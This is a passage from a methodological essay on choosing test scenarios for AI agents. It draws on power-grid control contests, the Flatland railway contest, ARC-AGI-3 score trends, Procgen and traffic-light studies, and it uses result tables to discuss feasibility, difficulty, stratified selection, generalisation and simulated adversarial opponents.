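Even the judgement on the last two is uncertain. In one of them, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line at six in the morning, and the power moved to smaller lines that had little spare capacity. Only the winning agent, from the Chinese company Baidu, survived this attack. It took 20 actions in four hours, some in sequences so long that human operators find them hard to analyse. It failed after a later attack, which the organisers think a human could probably have handled. That seems to conflict with calling the scenario "nearly impossible", unless the human would have used actions that the agents did not have.

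Judging a scenario by the moment of failure is unreliable in general, because the state of the grid at that moment depends on what the agent did earlier. A grid that can't be saved at ten o'clock may have been easy to save at eight. A failure that looks avoidable also doesn't prove that the rest of the week was manageable.

In the adaptability track, the organisers judged three scenarios infeasible because they began with many overloads. An agent had no chance to prepare for them, and the rules limited how much it could do at once. The evidence of infeasibility is stronger here than in the robustness track, because no earlier mistake by an agent could have caused the overloads.

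All seven unfinished scenarios in this track had a high share of renewables, either 27% or 32%. The 32% share was slightly above the 10% to 30% range that entrants had trained on. The organisers considered the other unfinished scenarios at 32% very hard but possible. In all of them, the agents had trouble getting renewable power away from the same substation.

Marot and colleagues suggest a new criterion to filter out these "hot start" scenarios but don't specify a cutoff. In the simplest version, organisers would run the do-nothing agent for a few steps and reject any scenario that begins with an overload. This would take little compute, but it would also remove scenarios in which a single action fixes the problem. Organisers would do better to try many actions during the opening steps and reject a scenario only if none of them keeps the grid running. They could also start the scenario several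 hours earlier, which keeps the difficult situation in the test and gives agents time to prepare.

None of these filters would catch a scenario that becomes impossible on the fourth day. Marot and colleagues accept that organisers often can't know in advance whether a scenario is feasible and may have to correct the selection afterwards. Under the 2020 scoring, an agent that failed later got a better score, so even an impossible scenario could still distinguish between agents, as long as they did not all fail at about the same time.

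### Tests that grow until the agent fails

Organisers can avoid some overly easy scenarios by considering the day of the week. In 50 representative months of data for the 2019 contest, Marot and colleagues counted 6,721 overloads on Wednesdays and 25 on Sundays, so a one-day scenario set on a Sunday would rarely have been a challenge. Predicting how good the entrants will be is harder.

Flatland, a train-scheduling contest, starts with trivial tests and makes them harder until the agent fails. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes the version sponsored by the Swiss, German and French railways. An agent directs trains across a grid of tracks to their stations. Trains cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on block each other for the rest of the episode. Trains also break down at random, for 20 to 50 steps at a time.

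The contest had 41 tests. The first had one train on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, and the last had 6,256 trains on a grid of 314 by 314. The number of trains grew by one per test at first, then by 8, by 75 and finally by 750.

Each test consisted of ten environments, which were the scenarios of this contest. They had the same size and number of trains but different rates of breakdown, from none at all to about one every 250 steps. Entrants could see examples of every test and generate as many more as they liked, but the 410 environments used for the ranking were secret. Every agent worked through them in order until one of three things happened:

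- It ran out of time on ten environments in a row.
- Fewer than 25% of the trains in a test reached their stations.
- The whole run had taken eight hours.

An agent had ten minutes to make its initial plan for an environment and ten seconds for each step after that. If it took longer, it scored zero for that environment. Otherwise it scored between 0 and 1, depending on how many trains arrived and how soon, and its total was the sum of these scores. The organisers' paper covers four of the teams in detail:

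| Team | Environments reached | Trains in the last one | Trains that arrived | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | 363 | 3,256 | 98.6% | 297.5 |
| JBR_HSE | 336 | 1,006 | 78.5% | 214.2 |
| Netcetera | 229 | 181 | 88.1% | 181.5 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | 230 | 181 | 66.4% | 127.9 |

This design is a good test of how an agent copes with growing traffic. Weak agents still get a meaningful score (the organisers' simple starter program scored 54.6), and the winner did not reach the end of the sequence. The organisers controlled the difficulty directly through the number of trains, so they didn't need a baseline agent to measure it. It also matters less if some trains can't arrive, because an agent still gets credit for those that do.

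However, the sequence mostly tests one kind of difficulty. The contest would not show whether an agent that handles a thousand trains on ordinary tracks would fail with twenty on an awkward layout.

### Speed and skill

Time limits make Flatland's results harder to interpret, because an agent can gain points by making better decisions or by making the same decisions faster. For example, in the winning team's records, its agent solved 349 environments and scored 282.6 with the basic method, then solved 352 and scored 285.4 after the team switched to a faster search algorithm.

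The team later made a change that had a larger effect, letting the agent plan routes for only some of the trains at the start and for the rest once those were moving. Together with other improvements, this brought the agent to 362 solved environments and a score of 297.5. Planning later saves computing time and also keeps the tracks from getting too crowded. Both contributed to the gain, but the score doesn't measure them separately.

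Netcetera's agent stopped only because its eight-hour time limit ran out. It had brought 88.1% of its trains to their destinations, compared with 78.5% for JBR_HSE, but JBR_HSE got through 107 more environments and finished well ahead. The percentages are not directly comparable because JBR_HSE's includes much larger tests that Netcetera's agent never reached.

After the contest, Laurent and colleagues ran the four agents for 90 hours without the stopping rules. The agents from An_Old_Driver and JBR_HSE gave more consistent results than the other two, and the organisers concluded that these two adapted better to different environments. JBR_HSE's lead over Netcetera therefore probably did not come from speed alone. Netcetera's team thought its agent was too cautious in very large environments.

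The limit of ten seconds per step makes sense for this task, since railway dispatchers have to decide while the trains are moving. The eight-hour total is harder to justify, because no dispatcher handles hundreds of separate networks in a row. The winning team had to tune how much effort its agent spent on each environment to finish the whole run within that total. Organisers could give every environment its own time limit and let each agent finish the sequence, but they would have to pay for much more computing time.

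### How fast difficulty expires

The Flatland organisers can make a harder test by adding trains. Organisers who design every scenario by hand can't do this, and their scenarios can become too easy within months. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games for testing AI agents, is an extreme case. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses from a few keys and a click. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal.

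*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the foundation checked that its games were neither too hard nor too easy. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. It sent games that failed back to the developers. This is the same kind of proof of solvability as in the 2019 power-grid contest, except that it covers every game in the set. Up to eight of the ten people may have failed an accepted game, so acceptance does not mean that everyone can solve it.

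An agent that acts at random was supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The foundation made exceptions for opening levels, which serve as tutorials, and random play solves one of them once in 355 tries. Lucky guesses were a concern because the two best entries in a 2025 preview contest explored as many actions as they could, hoping to find a solution.

These checks compare the games with people and with chance, so they could not predict how long the games would stay hard for AI. At the launch in March 2026, the four leading models that the foundation listed scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, put the best verified score in July at 7.78%. By November a model had reached 100%:

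| 2026 | Best-known result | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 100% figure is from ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026) quotes the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize.

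In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. So the games were hard partly because of how the foundation ran the models. The standard set-up is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapted one gives a better idea of what a model can do.

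The early scores also understate the models' abilities. A score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first, using twice as many actions as the human baseline, scores 1.7%. A model that scores below 1% may therefore still have completed some of the tutorials.

The games could barely rank the leading models in March, when all of them scored close to zero, or in November, when three models from different companies scored 100%, 99.09% and 97.72%. The games worked well for comparing the best models only in the months between. They still separate those models from smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82% in October.

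The scoring adds to the problem because a game's score can't exceed 100%, however few actions an agent needs. GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. Without the cap, organisers could keep ranking agents on the same games for longer.

An earlier set of puzzles from the same foundation stayed hard for only slightly longer. On *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026. A difficulty grade should therefore include its date and the names of the agents used to set it, and organisers of a yearly contest need harder scenarios in reserve.

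### The same games under contest conditions

The foundation also holds a yearly contest, ARC Prize, which used ARC-AGI-3 for one of its two tracks in 2026. It divided the games into three sets:

- 25 public games, which show entrants what to expect.
- 55 semi-private games, for testing commercial models over the internet, with a small risk that the games leak.
- 55 fully private games, which it reserves for the contest.

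The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so an entrant can't prepare for them just by mastering the public set. The public games were no longer much of a test by July, when Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 99% on them. The foundation has also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' actions.

Contest entries run without internet access and on limited hardware, which rules out the large commercial models that had reached 100% on the same benchmark. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had nine hours on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, had 72.56% when the foundation announced the results in December. The contest therefore still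 had room for better entries.

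## Varying the task and the operating conditions

Ten evenings of peak demand only show how agents cope with peak demand, even if every scenario is solvable and suitably hard. Organisers therefore also vary the task, which is what the agent has to handle, such as a morning overload, and the context, which is the conditions in which the task comes up, such as the day of the week, the season or the share of wind and solar power.

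Research papers often use these words differently. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) defines a context as a set of parameters that fixes an environment's behaviour and rewards, and a task as the resulting environment, so every new context makes a new task. The power-grid organisers' distinction is more useful for choosing scenarios because it helps explain failures. An agent that fails at evening peaks every day lacks a skill, while one that fails at them only on Mondays has probably learned the skill too narrowly.

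### Mornings, evenings and weekdays

In the 2019 power-grid contest, morning overloads and evening peaks were different tasks, and the day of the week was the context. The two are hard to separate in practice. These are the three busiest periods in Marot and colleagues' count of overloads, by day and hour:

| Hours | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | 43 | 397 | 693 | 294 | 264 | 0 | 0 |
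| 10–13 | 324 | 1,261 | 2,302 | 1,033 | 830 | 0 | 0 |
| 18–21 | 1,295 | 2,317 | 3,230 | 1,821 | 510 | 17 | 12 |

About 71% of Monday's overloads occur in the evening, but only 29% of Friday's do. Friday's largest share comes around midday, when solar production peaks. Changing the day therefore changes the task, and a weekend scenario mostly tests whether an agent leaves a calm grid alone.

If an organiser runs the morning test on a Wednesday and the evening test on a Monday, and an agent fails the evening test, nobody can tell whether the time or the day caused the failure. Running both tests on both days takes four scenarios instead of two, but it shows which one did.

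The day may matter less to the agents than to the organisers. After the 2020 contest, Marot and colleagues were surprised that few teams' agents used the month, weekday or hour, although the winning agent did. For an agent that uses only power flows, a Monday is just a pattern of supply and demand, so a second day with nearly the same pattern adds almost nothing to the test.

### When the right response is to do nothing

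The 2019 test set included a scenario without overloads and others whose overloads went away by themselves, to check whether agents refrained from unnecessary actions. CAGE 2, a cyber-defence contest, included an inactive attacker, which allows a similar check.

An agent can pass the scenario that has no overloads by following a simple rule. The winning agent in 2019 did nothing as long as every line was below 80% of its limit, and by 2020 the leading teams all used rules of this kind. The scenario therefore no longer distinguishes between good agents, though it still detects badly built ones.

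The rule doesn't help with an overload that goes away by itself, because the line is still above its limit. The agent has to judge whether the overload will last. In 2019 it could partly do this, because a moderately overloaded line stayed in service for two steps and agents received a forecast of production and consumption for the next step, with an error of about 5%. They could simulate doing nothing, and wait if the overload was about to disappear. An agent that switched a substation unnecessarily could not switch it again for 15 minutes, during which it might need to.

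Smart Dispatcher, an expert system and one of the better entries, acted far more often than the other leading agents and switched back and forth erratically when the grid was heavily loaded. The organisers suspected that it was causing some of its own overloads.

However, the scoring made these tests less strict than they sound. Agents earned points for spare capacity at every step, so useful switching raised the score even on a calm day. The organisers' own oracle acted every two or three steps on average. A scenario without overloads could therefore expose harmful actions, but not ones that were merely unnecessary. To detect those too, a contest would have to deduct points for each action.

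A test made up only of crises would miss the harmful actions too. Take two invented agents. Agent C completes 80% of crisis scenarios but only 90% of quiet ones, because it sometimes causes a blackout by switching when it has no need to. Agent D completes 75% of the crises and all of the quiet scenarios. If q is the share of quiet scenarios, the agents complete these percentages overall:

- Agent C: 80(1 − q) + 90q = 80 + 10q
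- Agent D: 75(1 − q) + 100q = 75 + 25q

Agent C wins a crisis-only test by five points, but agent D is better when more than a third of the scenarios are quiet. Quiet scenarios were more common than that on the 2019 grid, where an agent that never acted completed 109 of the 200 one-day scenarios that Lan and colleagues used.

### Pairing action with restraint

A few quiet scenarios have the opposite weakness, since an agent that never acts passes all of them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing AI agents that use software tools, for example to book travel or manage files, on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is a copy with one change that makes carrying it out wrong, such as making two records contradict each other. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

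An agent gets a pair right only if it acts in the case that calls for action and refuses in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The more lasting finding is that restraint was largely independent of skill at carrying out tasks, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

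Power-grid organisers could build similar pairs of scenarios, with the same overload on the same evening. Demand would fall ten minutes after the overload in one scenario and keep rising in the other. The forecasts would have to differ before the agent must decide, because otherwise it could only guess what demand would do.

Organisers also need to confirm that doing nothing is the right response. They can do this by restarting the simulator from the same moment and trying each possible action. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses this method to train a program that decides when to intervene in the work of a tool-using agent. Its labels for the best action were unstable, changing at 345 of 725 decision points over three runs. Intervening continuously lowered the benchmark score, while handing control back after three repeated choices led to gains. A grid simulator that replays the same events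 should give more consistent labels, but only if the agent that takes over after the tested action is also consistent.

The results should also show the two kinds of error separately. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, distinguishes "false passivity", where the assistant misses a routine it should have started, from "unwarranted intervention", where it starts something nobody needed. A single success rate would combine these errors even though they need opposite corrections.

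### Choosing a fixed number per condition

Organisers who want to cover several conditions can use stratified selection, dividing the pool by condition and taking a fixed number of scenarios from each part. The 2020 power-grid contest used 24 week-long scenarios in each track, two from each month. Each scenario included all seven days of the week, which the 2019 organisers had needed separate scenarios to cover. According to the rules on CodaLab, the scenarios might start on different weekdays.

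A random draw would rarely have covered the year so well. If every month is equally likely, 24 random weeks miss at least one month about 85% of the time. Covering the whole year matters because most of the scenarios that every agent failed in the robustness track were in the colder months. A draw with few winter weeks would have made all the agents look better and might have hidden the differences between them.

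Stratified selection also makes the mean score more precise. Let V be the average variance of an agent's scores within a month and B the variance between its monthly means. The variance of the mean over n scenarios is then:

- (V + B) / n for a random draw from the whole year
- V / n for a random draw of the same number from each month

For example, if V is 900 and B is 400, the standard error with 24 scenarios is 7.4 points for a plain random draw and 6.1 for a stratified draw. The gain is larger when months differ more and disappears when they don't differ at all.

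This calculation assumes a random choice within each month, but the 2020 organisers picked weeks to represent problems that operators face, such as high demand or high renewable production. Stratifying by month ensured that agents faced every season, but because the weeks within each month were hand-picked, an agent's mean score was not an estimate of how it would do over an ordinary year.

If organisers draw test scenarios purely at random, they can estimate an agent's mean score over the whole pool and attach a margin of error. Zetto and colleagues tested their agents on a held-out tenth of 1,004 four-week scenarios. If they drew that tenth at random, each agent's mean score on it should be close to its mean over the whole pool. However, a rare condition may come up only once in a random draw, or not at all.

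Hand-picking scenarios guarantees that a rare case appears, and with only ten scenarios it may be the only way to include an overload that goes away by itself. The result shows whether an agent can handle that case, but not how often it would succeed in general. Hand-picking may also miss problems the organisers haven't thought of. A good compromise is to draw scenarios at random within each condition, then add a few hand-picked cases and report them separately.

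A selected set of tasks can rank agents well even if it predicts their scores poorly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared ways of shortening eight benchmarks. Keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking, while results from random subsets of the same size varied a lot from draw to draw. With the best selection methods, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in all the comparisons, but the share of variation in full scores that the subset could predict fell from 90% to as little as 54%.

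That filter ignores conditions, however, and like NAVSIM's it would throw out the quiet scenarios that catch agents acting for no reason.

### Energy mixes the agents had not seen

The 2020 adaptability track tested whether agents could handle energy mixes they had not been trained on. Entrants trained their agents on five mixes with 10% to 30% renewables, and the hidden test used mixes with 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%.

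Each winnable scenario inside the training range seems to have been completed by at least one agent, including every scenario with 17% or 22% renewables. Of the seven scenarios that no agent completed, five had 32% renewables and two had 27%. By the organisers' account, the two at 27% were among those with impossible starts, so the higher share of renewables probably doesn't explain why agents failed them.

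That measure is generous because anything one agent achieved counts for the whole group. The winning agent scored 51.06 on a scale where completing a scenario is worth 80 points.

The 32% mix was unfamiliar to the agents, and it was also harder because more renewable power had to leave the same part of the grid. Either could explain the failures. Organisers could find out which mattered more by training some agents on data that includes the 32% mix and testing them on the same scenarios. If those agents also failed, unfamiliarity would not be the main problem. The effect of the season is also hard to separate from that of the mix, because the 24 scenarios could cover at most half of the 48 combinations of month and mix, and all three impossible starts were in October or November.

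Learned agents gained little from their training in this track. An expert system that van der Sar and colleagues call straightforward came second with 49.32 points. It simulated actions from a fixed list of 200. In the robustness track, the winner had led by more than 12 points.

The 2022 contest also had a new energy mix, with less than 3% of electricity from fossil fuels. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, gave entrants 32 years of training scenarios with that mix and let them generate more. The contest tested whether agents could run such a grid. Unlike the adaptability track, it did not test whether they could adjust to a mix they had not encountered before.

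### Inside and outside the training range

Researchers call a test interpolation when its conditions fall within the range of the training conditions, and extrapolation when they fall outside it. The 27% mix tested interpolation and the 32% mix tested extrapolation. A scenario can involve both when several conditions vary, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. For instance, a March week with 32% renewables combines a season covered in training with a mix outside the training range.

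*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ranks tests of generalisation by their likely difficulty. Interpolating between familiar values on an ordered scale, such as a percentage, is probably easiest. The next hardest test combines familiar values in new ways, with at least one value being an unordered category, such as a type of machine. Going beyond the familiar range of an ordered scale is harder, and an entirely new category is hardest.

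*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) used six simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a simulated robot walk. Each had a default version, a moderate version with randomly varied physical properties, and an extreme version with values outside the moderate range. For example, a pendulum's length was 1 in the default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the moderate version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

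These are the average success rates of two standard learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |

A2C and PPO tied on the default version and differed only on the varied tests. The averages also hide big differences between problems. A2C still succeeded 94% of the time when extrapolating on the pole-balancing problem, while PPO's success rate with a one-legged hopping robot fell from 86% to 40% and then to 10%.

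The extrapolation figure overstates how much performance agents with varied training would lose outside their training range, because it combines three tests, and in two of them the agents had trained only on the default version. An agent trained with only one pendulum length may fail with a slightly longer pendulum because its training had no variety.

### New levels and new games

The 2020 Procgen contest varied both the task and the context on a larger scale. Procgen is a set of simple video games that generate a new level, with a different layout and look, for each episode. Here, the game is the task and the level is the context. The organisers added four secret games to the 16 public ones (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*).

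Entrants submitted training code instead of finished agents. The organisers ran the code on each game separately, with a limit of eight million steps and two hours on one graphics card. In the generalisation track, each agent trained on 200 levels of a game, and the organisers then tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen levels. The sample-efficiency track had the same limit on steps, but agents could train on any number of levels.

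The secret games tested whether an entrant's learning method worked on a game that the entrant had not tuned it for. The code trained a new agent for each secret game, so the agents had to handle new levels but not new games.

The ten finalists' scores are averages over all 20 games, on a scale of about 0 to 1. These are five of them, along with the organisers' baseline:

| Team | 200 training levels | Rank | Unlimited levels | Rank |
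|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 | 1 | 0.768 | 1 |
| MSRL | 0.529 | 2 | 0.670 | 7 |
| Gamma | 0.490 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 | 8 | 0.734 | 2 |
| three_thirds | 0.369 | 10 | 0.692 | 6 |
| Baseline | 0.200 | | 0.370 | |

Every finalist scored lower with only 200 training levels than with unlimited levels, by between 0.14 and 0.32 points. TRI won both tracks, but the other finalists' ranks changed so much that the rank correlation between the tracks is only about 0.3. Teams could enter different code in each track, which may explain some of the change. Even so, a contest with only unlimited levels would have been a poor guide to which methods do well when training data has little variety.

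The number of games somewhat overstates the variety of the test, because most of the finalists got similar results on four of them. Their scores on two others, *leaper* and *dodgeball*, differed widely. The secret games made up half of the score in the second round but only a fifth in the final, where all 20 games had equal weight. A team could therefore have offset poor results on the secret games with good ones on the public games it had tuned for.

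### How a few instances changed the conclusions

Procgen generates a range of levels by design, but many studies of learning methods use only one or two instances of a task. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this task underspecification. For example, the task "control a traffic light" doesn't specify how many lanes there are, which turns drivers can make or how much traffic arrives. It covers many possible instances, and researchers often pick one that is arbitrary, typical or simplified.

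The researchers tested six ways of controlling traffic lights at 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City. Four were learning methods, which they trained separately for each intersection. The two conventional methods were a fixed schedule tuned to the intersection and "max pressure", which gives a green light where the most traffic has built up. Each method's score was its average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under an untuned fixed schedule, so a score below 1 means less delay than that schedule. The researchers weighted each type of intersection by how common it is.

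A learning method called IPPO scored a respectable 0.84 at a single intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, that earlier work had used. Across the whole family of intersections, it scored 1.7 and came last, well behind even the untuned schedule. Both conventional methods did better than all four learning methods, whose results also varied much more between intersections.

This is strong evidence that one instance can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence about traffic lights. Jayawardana and colleagues warn against using it to argue against learning methods for traffic lights. They suggest that designers may tune details such as the reward to one instance, in which case better tuning might recover some of the loss. The study also concerns methods trained separately for each instance, whereas most control contests test one finished agent in every scenario.

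Methods that perform equally well on one version of a standard test problem can perform differently on another. Four learning methods all got a perfect score on the usual version of the pole-balancing problem, but some scored lower than others across 576 versions with different physical properties. In a test with a simulated drone, two methods did equally well on one obstacle course, but their scores differed by about 0.75 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

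Training at all 164 intersections takes a lot of computation, so Jayawardana and colleagues looked for a smaller selection that gives nearly the same result. They grouped similar intersections, tested the most central one in each group and weighted its score by the group's size. This worked better than choosing at random, and it resembles stratified selection with one scenario per condition. They still needed about half of the intersections for reasonably accurate estimates, so ten or 24 scenarios may be far too few when conditions vary this much.

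### Matching how often conditions occur

Deliberately varying the test conditions can give rare ones too much weight, as the 2019 test set did with difficult days. Jayawardana and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the score sᵢ on each instance i by wᵢ, the share of real cases that resemble it, so the overall score is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The right weights for different energy mixes depend on the user. An operator whose grid gets 15% of its power from renewables cares most about the mix with 17% renewables, while a planner preparing for the next decade cares about the one with 32%. If no grid has a given mix yet, its weight can't be based on how often it occurs.

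If organisers report each condition separately, readers can apply their own weights. This is common in research on generalisation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for example, gives separate averages for the training contexts, new contexts inside the training range and new contexts outside it, each based on 20 contexts with ten runs per context. Jayawardana and colleagues recommend a performance profile, a graph of how scores are spread over the whole family of instances.

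Reporting results separately requires more scenarios. With two scenarios per month, a single blackout lowers an agent's completion rate for that month from 100% to 50%, so monthly rates are unreliable. Grouping the 24 scenarios by season gives six per group, which is better but still rough. A contest must also combine the results to name a winner, so its organisers can't leave the choice of weights entirely to readers.

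Reporting results separately for each condition is most useful when a condition is rare but dangerous. If a certain kind of storm affects one week in 50 and the test weeks reflect that frequency, an agent that causes a blackout in every such storm but does perfectly otherwise still completes 98% of its weeks. Only the separate figure for those storms shows that it fails in all of them.

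## Testing against opponents and sudden failures

In most of the scenarios described so far, demand, wind and sunshine follow the same course whatever the agent does. An opponent is a program that attacks or disturbs the system during the test. It can choose its attacks based on the state of the system, which depends partly on what the agent has done. For example, if an agent sends a lot of power over one line, the opponent may become more likely to cut that line. Entrants therefore can't learn which attacks to expect by studying recorded conditions.

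The drawback is that two agents in the same scenario no longer face the same test. One may lose an important line during the evening peak while the other loses a minor one at night, so luck affects the ranking more.

### From random faults to trained attackers

Disturbances can come from four sources:

- Random faults strike at times and places that have nothing to do with the agent, like the train breakdowns in Flatland.
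- A scripted opponent follows a fixed rule, which may include some chance and may take the state of the system into account.
- An adaptive opponent learns from many trials which attacks do the most damage to a particular agent.
- Other entrants' agents can serve as opponents when several agents share one world.

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, tested the agent that won the robustness track of the 2020 power-grid contest against random, scripted and adaptive attackers. Scenarios lasted up to 864 steps, or three days, and an attacker could cut one line every 50 steps.

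| Attacker | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| None | 864 |
| Random (all available lines equally likely) | 104 |
| Scripted (busier lines more likely) | 155 |
| Adaptive (trained against this agent) | 7 |

The contest had used this type of scripted attacker, but with far fewer attacks. The adaptive attacker usually needed only one attack to cause a blackout, even though the researchers had excluded lines whose loss would cause one immediately. The attacker had access to the agent's internal parameters, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a realistic threat.

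Attacks can also change a ranking. Pan and colleagues compared two agents from a spring 2020 contest in which agents faced no opponent. Without attacks, the winning agent, from the Korean university KAIST, scored 47.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, and the third-placed Nanyang agent scored 2.7. Against an attacker trained on the KAIST agent, that agent scored −81.7 and the Nanyang agent scored −64.9.

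That attacker puts the KAIST agent at a disadvantage, just as Test14-hard does with PDM-Closed. But the Nanyang agent also scored higher against an attacker trained on a third agent, with −6.8 to the KAIST agent's −23.1, although the KAIST agent kept the grid running slightly longer. So the choice of attacker probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

### The opponent in the 2020 robustness track

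Grid operators try to follow the "N-1" rule, under which the grid should keep working after the loss of any single line or power plant. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, part of the documentation for the simulator that L2RPN adopted after 2019, distinguishes two versions of the rule. The stricter version allows no line to overload after the loss, while the other accepts overloads that a quick corrective action can remove.

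Checking the rule completely would take too many runs. A week has 2,016 steps, so with ten possible targets, each scenario has about 20,000 combinations of line and starting time, even with only one attack per run. An ideal opponent would always cut the line whose loss would hurt the agent most, and an agent that survived this would also have survived losing any of the others. Such an opponent is very hard to build, so the designers settled for one that follows a simple rule.

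Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe how the opponent worked:

- It attacked once in every 24 hours, at a random time.
- Each attack cut one line for four hours, during which the agent could not reconnect it.
- Only ten of the grid's 59 lines were possible targets. Maintenance also affected these lines, so agents already had some practice in coping without them.
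- The probability of attacking a line was proportional to its current load divided by its average load.

The opponent weighted each line by its current load divided by its average load. The organisers' summary of the contest omits this division and describes the opponent as cutting one of the most heavily loaded lines. In Grid2Op's settings, one line has an average load of 60% of its limit and another has an average of 20%. If their current loads are 90% and 40%, their weights are 1.5 and 2, so the opponent is more likely to cut the line with the lower load.

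Omnes and colleagues divided by the average because they wanted the attacks to be both dangerous and evenly spread. Otherwise the attacks would usually have hit the same few busy lines, and entrants could have prepared for those alone. Dividing by the average may have made the attacks less dangerous, though. In Pan and colleagues' test, the 2020 winner survived longer against this opponent than against one that picked lines at random, while the KAIST agent survived for slightly less time against this opponent than against the random one.

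An agent that completed a week faced up to seven attacks and had to manage without one of the lines for about a sixth of the time. Across all 24 test scenarios, an agent faced at most 168 attacks, or about 17 per line.

The organisers did not train an adaptive opponent because they would have needed a range of reliable agents to train it against. They also had to set the opponent's behaviour before the contest, while the agents would keep improving.

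### Agents from contests with and without attacks

After the contest, Omnes and colleagues also ran three of its leading agents in the spring 2020 contest, and ran an agent from that contest against the opponent. In both contests, an agent that does nothing scores 0, and completing a scenario is worth 80.

| Agent | Without opponent | With opponent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, winner of the robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 |
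| Huawei, second | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 |
| lujixiang, third | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 |
| zenghsh3, from the spring contest | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 |
| Simple baseline (reco_powerline) | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 |

The agent from the contest without attacks lost two thirds of its score when the opponent was added, while the 2020 winner lost only a seventh. This is consistent with the idea that practising against attacks makes agents more robust. The test also shows that a high score without attacks can be misleading. The third-placed agent scored best without the opponent because it kept energy losses low, even though it failed one of those scenarios.

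However, van der Sar and colleagues note that agents in the later contest could also change the output of power plants, although Omnes and colleagues call the opponent the only major difference between the contests. Four of the top five robustness teams combined changes in output with switching, and Marot and colleagues think changing output was probably necessary in the hardest scenarios.

Entrants in the later contest also had more time to improve their methods. The agent from the spring contest came from Baidu too, so the comparison is partly between Baidu's earlier and later work. Shortly before the deadline, Baidu's later team gained about ten points from a new training method, roughly as much as its agent lost to the opponent. All three later agents also did better than the spring agent without attacks, so they may have been better agents in general.

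Omnes and colleagues accept that they can't settle the question with only one strong agent from the earlier contest. Marot and colleagues are less cautious and credit training against an opponent.

Chance may also matter. The top three agents scored 59.26, 46.89 and 44.62 in the contest itself, so Huawei's score was 5.5 points higher in the later test. Different random attacks could explain the increase, although the scenarios may also have differed.

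A cleaner comparison keeps the agent's design the same and varies only its training. Pan and colleagues did this with the KAIST agent, again with a possible attack every 50 steps. These are the average numbers of steps survived, out of 864:

| Attacker in training | No attacks | Random attacker | Contest's type of attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
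| Contest's type | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Adaptive | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

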